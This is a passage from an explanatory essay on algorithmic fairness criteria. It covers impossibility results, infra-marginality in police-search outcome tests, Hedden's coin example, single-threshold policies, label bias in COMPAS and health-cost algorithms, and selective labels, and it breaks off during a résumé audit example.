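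The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 16 percentage points. Part of this loss may be unrelated to fairness because the tool, unlike the original models, maximised balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight however rare it is.

Groups can be flagged at nearly equal rates even when many of the flags are wrong, as in one of the lending results. Before the adjustment, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of those flagged would have repaid.

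Narla adjusted the models separately for equal selection rates and for equal error rates, and did not measure precision or false omission rate. The evaluation is therefore good evidence about how reliably one method closes the gap it targets, but it provides little evidence about the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

### Do the impossibility results matter in practice?

Bell and colleagues conclude that the impossibility theorem "is not a rigid barrier to equitable machine learning", and that its influence has led developers to settle for one metric when they could pursue several. They argue that base rates often differ by only 10 to 15 points and that a tolerance of 5 points is reasonable in many settings. Pleiss and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theorem.

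The two papers address partly different questions. Pleiss and colleagues require calibration and hold the quality of the predictions fixed, while Bell and colleagues allow tolerances and let a program that knows the labels choose the predictions. Under both approaches, the conflict grows with the difference in base rates and with prediction error, as the accounting identity implies. For example, suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a classifier has the same TPR and the same FPR in both. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the precision gap is 4 percentage points and the FOR gap is 3, both within Bell and colleagues' tolerance. With a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.35, about the accuracy of COMPAS, the gaps are 10 and 9 points.

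Trained models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Impossibility* (2022), Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues trained classifiers to be accurate while also shrinking whichever separation or sufficiency gap was largest. One task was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The groups were the colours of the images, with base rates of 69% and 29%. The classifier was wrong about 4% of the time, and all four gaps fell to between 3 and 4 points despite the 40-point difference in base rates. On COMPAS, where errors are far more common, the TPR gap fell from about 20 points to 9 and the FPR gap fell to 4, but the precision gap was still 12. On a US education survey, the precision gap was 21 points.

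Gultchin and colleagues see this as a reason to look for a good balance instead of giving up on one criterion. But under their own theorem and Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate one, the two gaps can both be small only if predictions are highly accurate or base rates are nearly equal. For tasks as hard as predicting reoffending, the conflict is still large enough to affect many people, though the optimists have the better case where either condition roughly holds.

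Elzayn and Goldin argue that unfairness is a matter of degree, so a gap of 4 points is not harmless just because the tolerance is 5. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass every test on a finite list, exactly or within a tolerance, and still violate another criterion if the groups' data differ enough, even when base rates are equal.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict between calibration and balance can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income or an exam mark. Elzayn and Goldin prove this with a counterexample, which is easy to adapt to the college.

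Suppose final marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an entrance test shows only whether an applicant's mark will be above 50. The college predicts 75 for applicants above 50 and 25 for the rest. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, group and mark are unrelated. The average mark is then 70 in group A and 30 in group B.

The predictions are calibrated within groups, because applicants with a prediction of 75 have an average mark of 75 in both groups. They are also balanced, because any two applicants with the same mark receive the same prediction, regardless of group. Yet the groups' average marks differ by 40, and the predictions are wrong by 12.5 marks on average.

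With a yes-or-no label, scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can only be too low for people with label 1 and too high for people with label 0. The group with more label-1 people therefore gets more of the underestimates. A predicted mark, however, can be wrong in either direction. In the upper half, the college underestimates applicants who will get 90 and overestimates those who will get 60, and group A has the same share of both. In the general form of the identity, the total is the covariance between A's share of the people at each outcome and the average error at that outcome. This covariance is zero here because A's share is the same at both marks. Predicting a quantity more accurately can increase the total, which cannot happen with two labels.

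The conflict returns if the college records only whether applicants reach a pass mark of 60. In each group, 80% of the applicants it predicts will score 75 pass, and nobody else does. Selecting the applicants with that prediction therefore meets sufficiency and gives both groups a TPR of 1, but the FPR is 64% in A and 2% in B.

Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility holds for quantities. As the outcome rises, group A's share of the people at each outcome must either never fall or never rise, and the average prediction must not change faster than the outcome. The college breaks the second condition because its prediction jumps by 50 at a mark of 50. Models that pull their predictions towards the average are more likely to meet that condition.

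Having more than two categories isn't enough to avoid the conflict. The proof by Grazioso and colleagues fails to cover the counterexample only because nobody with a mark below 50 receives a 75, and most real models make at least a few such mistakes.

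## Whether unequal rates show unfair treatment

When base rates differ, a classifier that makes mistakes will almost always have unequal rates of some kind. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, policymakers, journalists and advocates still often judge algorithms by such gaps. A 2019 bill in Idaho, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. The argument for such a rule has three steps:

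1. People with the same outcome deserve the same chance of error.
2. The classifier gives them different chances depending on their group.
3. It therefore treats some of them unfairly because of their group.

### Alike in outcome or alike in risk

The first premise applies the principle that we should treat like cases alike, which doesn't by itself specify what makes cases alike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to this principle. If people are alike when they behave the same way, those who don't reoffend should have the same chance of a low-risk rating, as separation requires. If they are alike when they have the same score, that score should be equally predictive for all of them, as sufficiency requires.

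A decision maker can act only on what is known at the time. Suppose two applicants would both finish a college's course, but one has excellent marks and the other has poor ones. The college has a good reason to treat them differently, even though they will turn out to have the same label. The first premise is therefore too strict as a rule for individual decisions. It is more plausible as a rule about groups, which says that members of one group should not be underestimated more often than members of another.

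The premise is also more appealing when the label describes something already true. Someone the police wrongly match in a face search was already the wrong person when the search was run, but a defendant rated high-risk has not yet either reoffended or stayed out of trouble.

### How one threshold produces different error rates

A new version of the college example shows that the second premise is ambiguous. Suppose 2,000 people apply from each group and the college knows every applicant's exact chance of finishing. Half of group A and one eighth of group B have a 90% chance, and everyone else has a 10% chance. The college admits everyone whose chance is above 50%.

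| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, would finish | 900 | 225 |
| Admitted, would not finish | 100 | 25 |
| Rejected, would finish | 100 | 175 |
| Rejected, would not finish | 900 | 1,575 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Any two applicants with the same chance of finishing get the same decision, whatever their group. Yet the college rejects 10% of the future finishers in A and 44% of those in B. Most of A's future finishers had a good chance of finishing, but 175 of the 400 in B had only a 10% chance.

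People with the same outcome and the same risk have the same chance of error, whichever group they belong to. When people are compared by outcome alone, the chance of error differs between the groups, but only because their risks differ. The second premise is true in this looser sense, but that does not show that the college used group membership against anyone.

Marginal applicants are those closest to the threshold, and a college that holds both groups to the same standard uses the same threshold for each. Error rates also include people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

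Precision has the same weakness. It is equal for both groups in the table only because everyone the college admits has the same chance of finishing. If the promising applicants in B had a 60% chance instead, the college would still admit them, and precision would be 0.90 in A and 0.60 in B. An auditor might conclude that the college had lowered its standard for group B, although it applied the same 50% threshold to everyone.

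In an expanded 2023 version of their paper, for example, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. The false positive rates, which are the shares of people without diabetes who are screened, are 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans.

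A single threshold normally produces unequal rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient violates both independence and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a tiny change in the distributions would remove them.

### Police searches and hidden thresholds

Infra-marginality first attracted attention in tests of human decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination in lending by comparing how often approved borrowers repay. If minority borrowers repay more often than white ones, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. This "outcome test" compares precision across groups, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular ways of detecting discrimination.

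Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The problem of infra-marginality in outcome tests for discrimination*, show that the same selection rates and precision can result from discrimination against either group. In their hypothetical example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates could come from a police force that discriminates against red drivers by searching them when their risk is above 30%, but searching blue drivers only when their risk is above 35%. They could equally come from a force that discriminates against blue drivers, with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers.

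Simoiu and colleagues then tried to estimate the thresholds from 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. For each racial group in each department, there are three unknowns: the average risk, how widely risk varies, and the threshold. The data provide only two figures, the search rate and the share of searches that find something. Two figures can't determine three unknowns, so the researchers assumed that the average and spread of risk are each made up of one component for the driver's race and another for the department.

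| Drivers | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

By these estimates, police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker suspicion than white drivers. Precision differs by only 3 points between white and Black drivers, so someone comparing precision alone would have seen little sign of this.

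In Raleigh, comparing precision gave a misleading result. Searches of Black drivers found contraband 16% of the time and searches of white drivers 13%, which on Becker's test suggests bias against white drivers. But the estimated threshold for searching was lower for Black drivers, at 6% compared with 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers. Such searches usually succeed, so they would have raised the average for Black drivers.

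The thresholds are still estimates, and they depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which nobody can observe directly. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop, but they could still be misleading if thresholds varied with something related to race, such as the time of day.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

So far, when the college's error rates have differed between groups, the base rates have differed too. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives an example with equal base rates and the best possible predictor.

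Everyone receives a coin and goes to one of two rooms, both at random. Each coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

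| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| FOR | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, including independence, equal error rates, equal precision and balance. The predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups, because Room A has clearer cases, with coins whose chances of heads are further from 0.5. Since nobody in either room has a complaint about unfair treatment, Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair. None of the other ten criteria is therefore necessary for fairness, on his view, and violating them doesn't count even slightly against a predictor.

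Hedden is more tentative in arguing for calibration, on the grounds that without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. He tests this idea with a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A predictor can be calibrated only by using the room. If fairness also requires ignoring group membership, no predictor for these rooms can be fair. Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

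### Replies to Hedden

One objection is that the predictions in the example don't affect anyone. Hedden replies that even if prizes and penalties were attached to them, nobody would be treated unfairly because of their room. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system. But they argue that his reasoning does not apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of these.

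Other philosophers doubt that rooms can stand in for races or sexes. According to Hellman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone argued in 2023 that a group's actual history can give us reasons to care about a model's performance. On their account, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin example doesn't refute this standard, because nobody could predict room B's coins any better and the people in room B are not disadvantaged.

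Hedden admits that the rooms are unrealistic but thinks a single counterexample is enough. He adds that one could randomly divide real borrowers or defendants between two rooms, and a perfectly calibrated predictor might again violate the other criteria. If the rooms were large, though, random assignment would give them nearly the same spread of risks, and the gaps would usually be small. A large gap between real social groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance. The explanation may be, as Hedden thinks, an unjust society rather than an unfair predictor, but we can't tell which from the coin example.

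In 2023, Beigang instead tried to repair the criteria by proposing that auditors compare people from the two groups who match in every respect except group membership. In the college example, both error-rate gaps disappear if the auditor pairs each applicant from B with one from A who has the same chance of finishing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to such matching when the groups are races or sexes. Men are steered towards mathematics and women away from it, so a woman and a man who both studied mathematics may differ in more than sex. Matching people by subject then removes from the comparison part of what it means to be treated as a woman.

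Calibration has critics too. Hu argued in 2025 that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups, such as women and men, but that only a perfectly accurate score can be calibrated for every group to which people belong. Suppose 70 of the 100 people who score 0.7 have label 1. We could always divide them into two groups of 50 so that everyone in the first group has label 1 but only 40% of the second group does. A score of 0.7 would be wrong for both groups. Eva, another philosopher in the debate, replies that only socially significant groups matter. But people belong to many of these at once, and a score that is right for women and for Black people may be wrong for Black women. The objection is weaker in the coin example, where each coin's label gives the person's true chance.

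*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with people to question whether fairness requires calibration. In ordinary hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to make a decision unfairly biased, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should be different. If fairness doesn't require calibration, developers may in principle adjust a score to counteract unequal false positive rates.

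Hedden's example seems to me decisive against treating error-rate gaps as unfair by definition.

 It leaves open whether such gaps are useful evidence of unfairness.

### Error rates as evidence

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness and so set an incoherent standard. The college example can illustrate this. Suppose another 5,400 people from group A apply, none of whom has any chance of finishing, and the college rejects them all. The false positive rate in A falls from 0.10 to 0.016, the same as in B, although every original applicant gets the same decision as before.

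According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long thinks that fairness requires giving equal weight to each group's risk of error and the harm it causes. If mistakes harm one group more, the decision maker should use different thresholds. Excessive bail, for example, may be a heavier burden on an already disadvantaged group. Long therefore rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but does not conclude that everyone must face the same threshold.

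In 2020, Hellman defended a more modest use of error rates. A court that decides whom to detain has to judge how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and fairness requires it to weigh the two errors the same way for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between the groups, the court may have weighed the errors differently. Hellman treats the difference as a sign of unfairness, but not proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

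The college's figures show this. A threshold of 50% gives both kinds of mistake equal weight in both groups, but the college makes 100 false positives and 100 false negatives in A (a ratio of 1 to 1) and 25 false positives and 175 false negatives in B (1 to 7). In work from 2025, Babic and Johnson King also use this ratio to judge whether a decision maker cares equally about each group, and they too treat a difference only as initial evidence.

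A gap in rates is stronger evidence of unfair treatment when fair treatment would be unlikely to produce it. When base rates differ widely, a single threshold will usually produce large gaps, so an auditor learns little from finding one. A large gap between groups with similar base rates is stronger evidence. Hedden accepts that violating a fairness criterion can be initial evidence of unfairness, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar distributions of risk. An auditor who finds a large gap despite similar base rates can check whether the thresholds differ, or whether the features predict the outcome less well for one group.

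Equal rates do not prove fair treatment either. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) points out that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two biases cancel in the final selection rates. Ferrara's test uses a second classifier to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to each of the model's predictions. The model fails the test if the second classifier does better than chance.

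This standard is stricter than requiring equal treatment for equal risks. Suppose the college considers only each applicant's chance of finishing. Guessing that applicants with a high chance belong to group A and the rest to group B would be right 69% of the time. The college would fail Ferrara's test even though it applies the same rule to every applicant.

### When equalising makes people worse off

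Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that equalising rates can make some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, equalising Classifier 2's TPRs took places from group A without adding any for group B.

The alternative is to level up by raising B's TPR to 0.90. In the example with known chances, the college would have to admit another 1,350 people from B who each have a 10% chance of finishing. Only 135 of them would finish. If failing the course leaves people with debts, many of the 1,350 might be worse off too.

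Equalising rates can also harm members of both groups. In the diabetes example, doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a useful test, and some White Americans at low risk would get a test that doctors would not advise.

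Defenders of equal error rates can reply that the objection is to a remedy, not to the measurement. A gap can prompt a college to look for better information about group B, which need not harm group A. Lazar and Stone's standard has this advantage, since they object to a gap only when someone could reduce it by improving predictions for the disadvantaged group at a reasonable cost. Defenders can also cite Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives to collect better data, but people who lose loans or places in the meantime are still harmed.

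Levelling down is also less of a worry when places are scarce, because a place that the college withdraws from one applicant goes to another. The question is then who should have it. In the diabetes example, withholding a test from one person helps nobody, because it doesn't free up a test for anyone else.

### One threshold for everyone

Critics of equal error rates usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive this rule for pretrial detention. Let p be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured as a fraction of the harm of one violent crime. The expected benefit of detaining the defendant is

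p − c

The net benefit of detaining a defendant is positive only if their risk, p, is above c. This holds for each defendant separately, so the best policy detains everyone above c and nobody below it, whatever their race. If the court must also equalize false positive rates across races, the best policy generally needs a different threshold for each race. For example, it might detain white defendants with a risk above 10% and Black defendants with a risk above 20%.

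In medical screening, the risk threshold is the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should screen patients whose risk is above 2%. The case for this rule is especially strong here because it serves each patient's own interests.

The derivation assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detaining any defendant costs the same, and it ignores long-term effects. Long's point about unequal costs challenges the second assumption, because a different detention cost c means a different threshold.

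The rule's fairness also depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates. If doctors predict diabetes without using race, they underestimate the risk for Asian patients and overestimate it for White patients. A 1.5% threshold is then effectively about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that leaving out race can harm both groups, but they acknowledge that using it could encourage false beliefs about innate racial differences and that the law sometimes forbids it. Biased labels can also distort the estimates, even if the model includes every relevant feature.

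Even a perfectly calibrated estimate depends on which features the decision maker chose to collect. Suppose that, among the college's 1,750 unpromising applicants from B, interviews could identify 150 applicants with an 80% chance of finishing. Admitting them would raise B's TPR from 0.56 to 0.86. With or without the interviews, the college would apply the same 50% threshold to everyone and its scores would be calibrated. But without the interviews, it would reject 120 more people who would finish.

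Grant calls a related problem "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing it. A lender can exploit this by deliberately ignoring informative features, and an audit that compares only people who look alike on the lender's chosen features won't detect it. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, where lenders discriminate by neighbourhood, so controlling for a borrower's neighbourhood hides the discrimination.

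Fairness does not always require decisions to depend on risk, either. Airports put everyone's bags through a scanner, although some passengers are far less likely than others to carry a weapon. Hellman observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many people see this as the fair procedure and would object to extra checks on high-risk passengers.

Even when every estimate is accurate, a single threshold can perpetuate earlier injustice, such as the worse schooling that might explain group B's lower base rate. Hellman argues that decision makers have a moral reason not to perpetuate such injustice, although other reasons may outweigh this one. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

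Hedden would rather deal with such injustice outside the predictor. He compares the predictor to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city can keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes, and a government could leave accurate risk scores alone and pay reparations, reform criminal justice or change how courts use the scores. But a company that sells risk scores cannot do most of these things, and the people who could may refuse. Hedden accepts that in some such cases there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor.

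## When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

Separation and sufficiency both treat the recorded label as true, as does any estimate of people's risks from past data. But the records may contain more errors for one group, as when a court uses arrests as a record of crime and police catch offenders in one group more often than those in another. The label may also measure something other than what the decision maker cares about, such as the cost of a patient's treatment instead of their health. And the outcome may be unknown for people who were turned down. Independence avoids these problems only because it doesn't use labels.

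### Errors in one group's labels

Suppose Classifier 1 makes the same predictions as before, but the college wrongly records a quarter of group B's finishers as non-finishers. Group A's labels are all correct. If the errors are random, they affect 40 of the 160 group B finishers the classifier selected and 10 of the 40 it turned down.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
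| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Group B, true labels | 160 | 160 | 40 | 640 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Group B, recorded labels | 120 | 200 | 30 | 650 | 0.80 | 0.235 | 0.375 |

Group B's measured TPR stays at 0.80 because the errors remove the same share of selected and rejected finishers. But 40 correct selections now count as false positives, which raises the FPR and lowers precision. With the same predictions, an auditor would find an FPR gap of 3.5 points instead of 0 and a precision gap of 42.5 points instead of 30.

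The errors may not be random. A college might lose track of its weaker finishers more often, for example, and the classifier is more likely to have rejected those. The same 50 errors can then give very different results:

| Mislabelled finishers in group B | Measured TPR | Measured FPR | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 selected, 10 rejected (random) | 0.80 | 0.235 | 0.375 |
| 50 selected | 0.73 | 0.247 | 0.344 |
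| 10 selected, 40 rejected | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.469 |

In the second row, the classifier seems to miss more finishers in B than in A, and in the third it seems to miss none in B. The measured FPR is a weighted average of the selection rates for true non-finishers and mislabelled finishers, so it is too high whenever the classifier selects mislabelled finishers more often than true non-finishers.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work backwards from the recorded labels to the range of possible true rates. They assume that errors only turn a true 1 into a 0. If m people in a group are mislabelled, and the counts are the recorded ones, the limits are:

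| True rate | Lowest | Highest | Group B, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | TP / (TP + FN + m) | (TP + m) / (TP + FN + m) | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| FPR | (FP − m) / (FP + TN − m) | FP / (FP + TN − m) | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | (TP + m) / (TP + FP) | 0.38 to 0.53 |

The last column uses the recorded counts from the random case. Only 5% of group B is mislabelled, but an auditor who doesn't know which 5% can't tell whether B's TPR is above or below A's 0.80.

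Checking a sample of records by hand can narrow these ranges, but the sample has to include people with a recorded 0. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why, using LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. These labels mark a kind of job rather than an outcome, but the problem is the same. The labels passed a precision check, but the model had missed better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. A blind check of postings from both label groups corrected the estimate.

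### Arrests as a record of crime

The COMPAS data record new arrests rather than new crimes. To see how much this could matter, Fogliato and colleagues treated the labels of Black defendants as correct and supposed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. That would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, which would remove the mathematical conflict between the fairness criteria.

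The gaps in error rates would remain, however. With ProPublica's counts, the limits above put the true FPR for white defendants between 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. COMPAS would miss between 37% and 60% of white reoffenders, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. Most ways of distributing the uncaught reoffenders would make the disparities larger than the measured ones. Unequal base rates therefore may not fully explain the gaps ProPublica found.

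Calibration results were also sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but it would have failed if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught. In data from Pennsylvania, a score that the researchers built was clearly miscalibrated by race, but it could have been calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both figures are for errors placed where they would have the most effect, so they show that such changes are possible but not how likely they are.

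Whether police miss white offenders more often than Black offenders depends on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million incidents reported to police in 16 US states. Within states, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders, but arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. This was mainly because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. The data leave out unreported crimes, so they can't show how well arrests track all violent offending. Still, an auditor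 who adjusted every arrest label in the same direction could make the measurement worse.

### When developers train on the wrong labels

Faulty labels also change a classifier's predictions if developers train it on them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of a disadvantaged group's training labels from 1 to 0 had a large effect on that group's TPR. This harmed equal opportunity more than underrepresenting the group in the data did. Even when the label errors were weak, leaving the group out of training could be better than training on its faulty labels.

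The damage from wrong labels depends partly on whether the model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images in which researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's disease cases as healthy, then tested the models on correct labels. The models mostly recovered by learning from the other group's correct labels when the groups were hard to distinguish, but accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group when they were easy to distinguish.

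An audit that uses the same faulty labels can miss this harm, and a developer who relies on it to close the gap between groups could widen the true gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of models that mark out regions of an image. As the researchers corrupted more of one group's labels in a set of face photographs, the gap measured against those labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against the correct labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

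### Predicting cost instead of illness

A label can be recorded accurately but measure the wrong thing. Many US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme.

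| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This is because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduce the care Black patients get.

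Suppose, as an invented example, that each chronic condition costs $8,000 a year for a white patient and $6,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would each cost $24,000 a year, so a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score. The predictor satisfies sufficiency when the label is cost but violates it when the label is health, and predicting cost more accurately would not fix the violation.

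Diagnoses are also an imperfect label, since patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the training label had a smaller effect. In models the researchers trained themselves, the top 3% of patients was 14.1% Black when the label was cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

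The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and they want every audit to name and justify the proxies a system uses. Fairness constraints can't make up for a badly chosen label if they use that same label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that enforcing such constraints in simulations with a biased proxy fails to correct the bias.

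### Outcomes known only for the people selected

Colleges, lenders and courts usually learn outcomes only for the people they admit, approve or release.

If the college admits exactly the people Classifier 1 selects, it can calculate the selection rate and precision for each group. The other rates depend on how many of the rejected applicants would have finished. In group B that could be anyone from none to all of the 680. The ranges narrow if the college can assume that rejected applicants are, on average, no more likely to finish than admitted ones:

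| Rate | A, no assumption | B, no assumption | A, with assumption | B, with assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.44 to 1 | 0.19 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| FPR | 0.17 to 1 | 0.19 to 1 | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| FOR | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.50 |

The true TPR is 0.80 in both groups, but even with the assumption, the college's data are consistent with a large TPR gap in either direction.

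Precision is harder to estimate for a new classifier because it may select people whom the college used to reject, and nobody knows how they would have done. Testing it only on past students doesn't solve this problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a policy trained to reduce the disparity among accepted people can learn to mask the true disparity. Developers can instead predict the missing labels, but errors in those predictions distort the fairness measure.

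The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the people who would otherwise be rejected. Suppose the college gives places to a random 10% of the 680 group B applicants it would have rejected. About 4 of these 68 students would finish, so the college would estimate that about 40 of the 680 would have finished, and that the TPR is 160 / 200 = 0.80. The estimate is imprecise because so few of the students finish, and the other 64 would start a course they wouldn't complete. A lender using this method would have to absorb extra defaults, and a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous.

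Existing decisions are sometimes haphazard enough that an analyst can weight each selected person to stand in for similar people who were rejected. If a lender approved one in five applicants with the same recorded features, each approved applicant would count five times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) sets out two conditions for this. Among people with the same recorded features, those selected must be as likely to have label 1 as those rejected, and people with every combination of features must have some chance of selection. The first condition can fail if a judge acts on something seen in court that the data don't record. The second fails for a college that never admits anyone below a fixed threshold.

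Without such conditions, bounds can still support some decisions. When accuracy means the share of correct predictions and fairness means equal selection rates, Liu, Molinari and Velez can test whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm might be impossible to improve. If the data rule that out, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. An auditor could then recommend replacing the algorithm without knowing its TPR.

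### Résumés that differ in age

In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike apart from a characteristic such as age, so a difference in the average response shows how employers treat that characteristic. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier study in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants (aged about 30) and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

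The researchers trained classifiers to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its past decisions. They used a common method to make the training data look fair, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each classifier then selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores.

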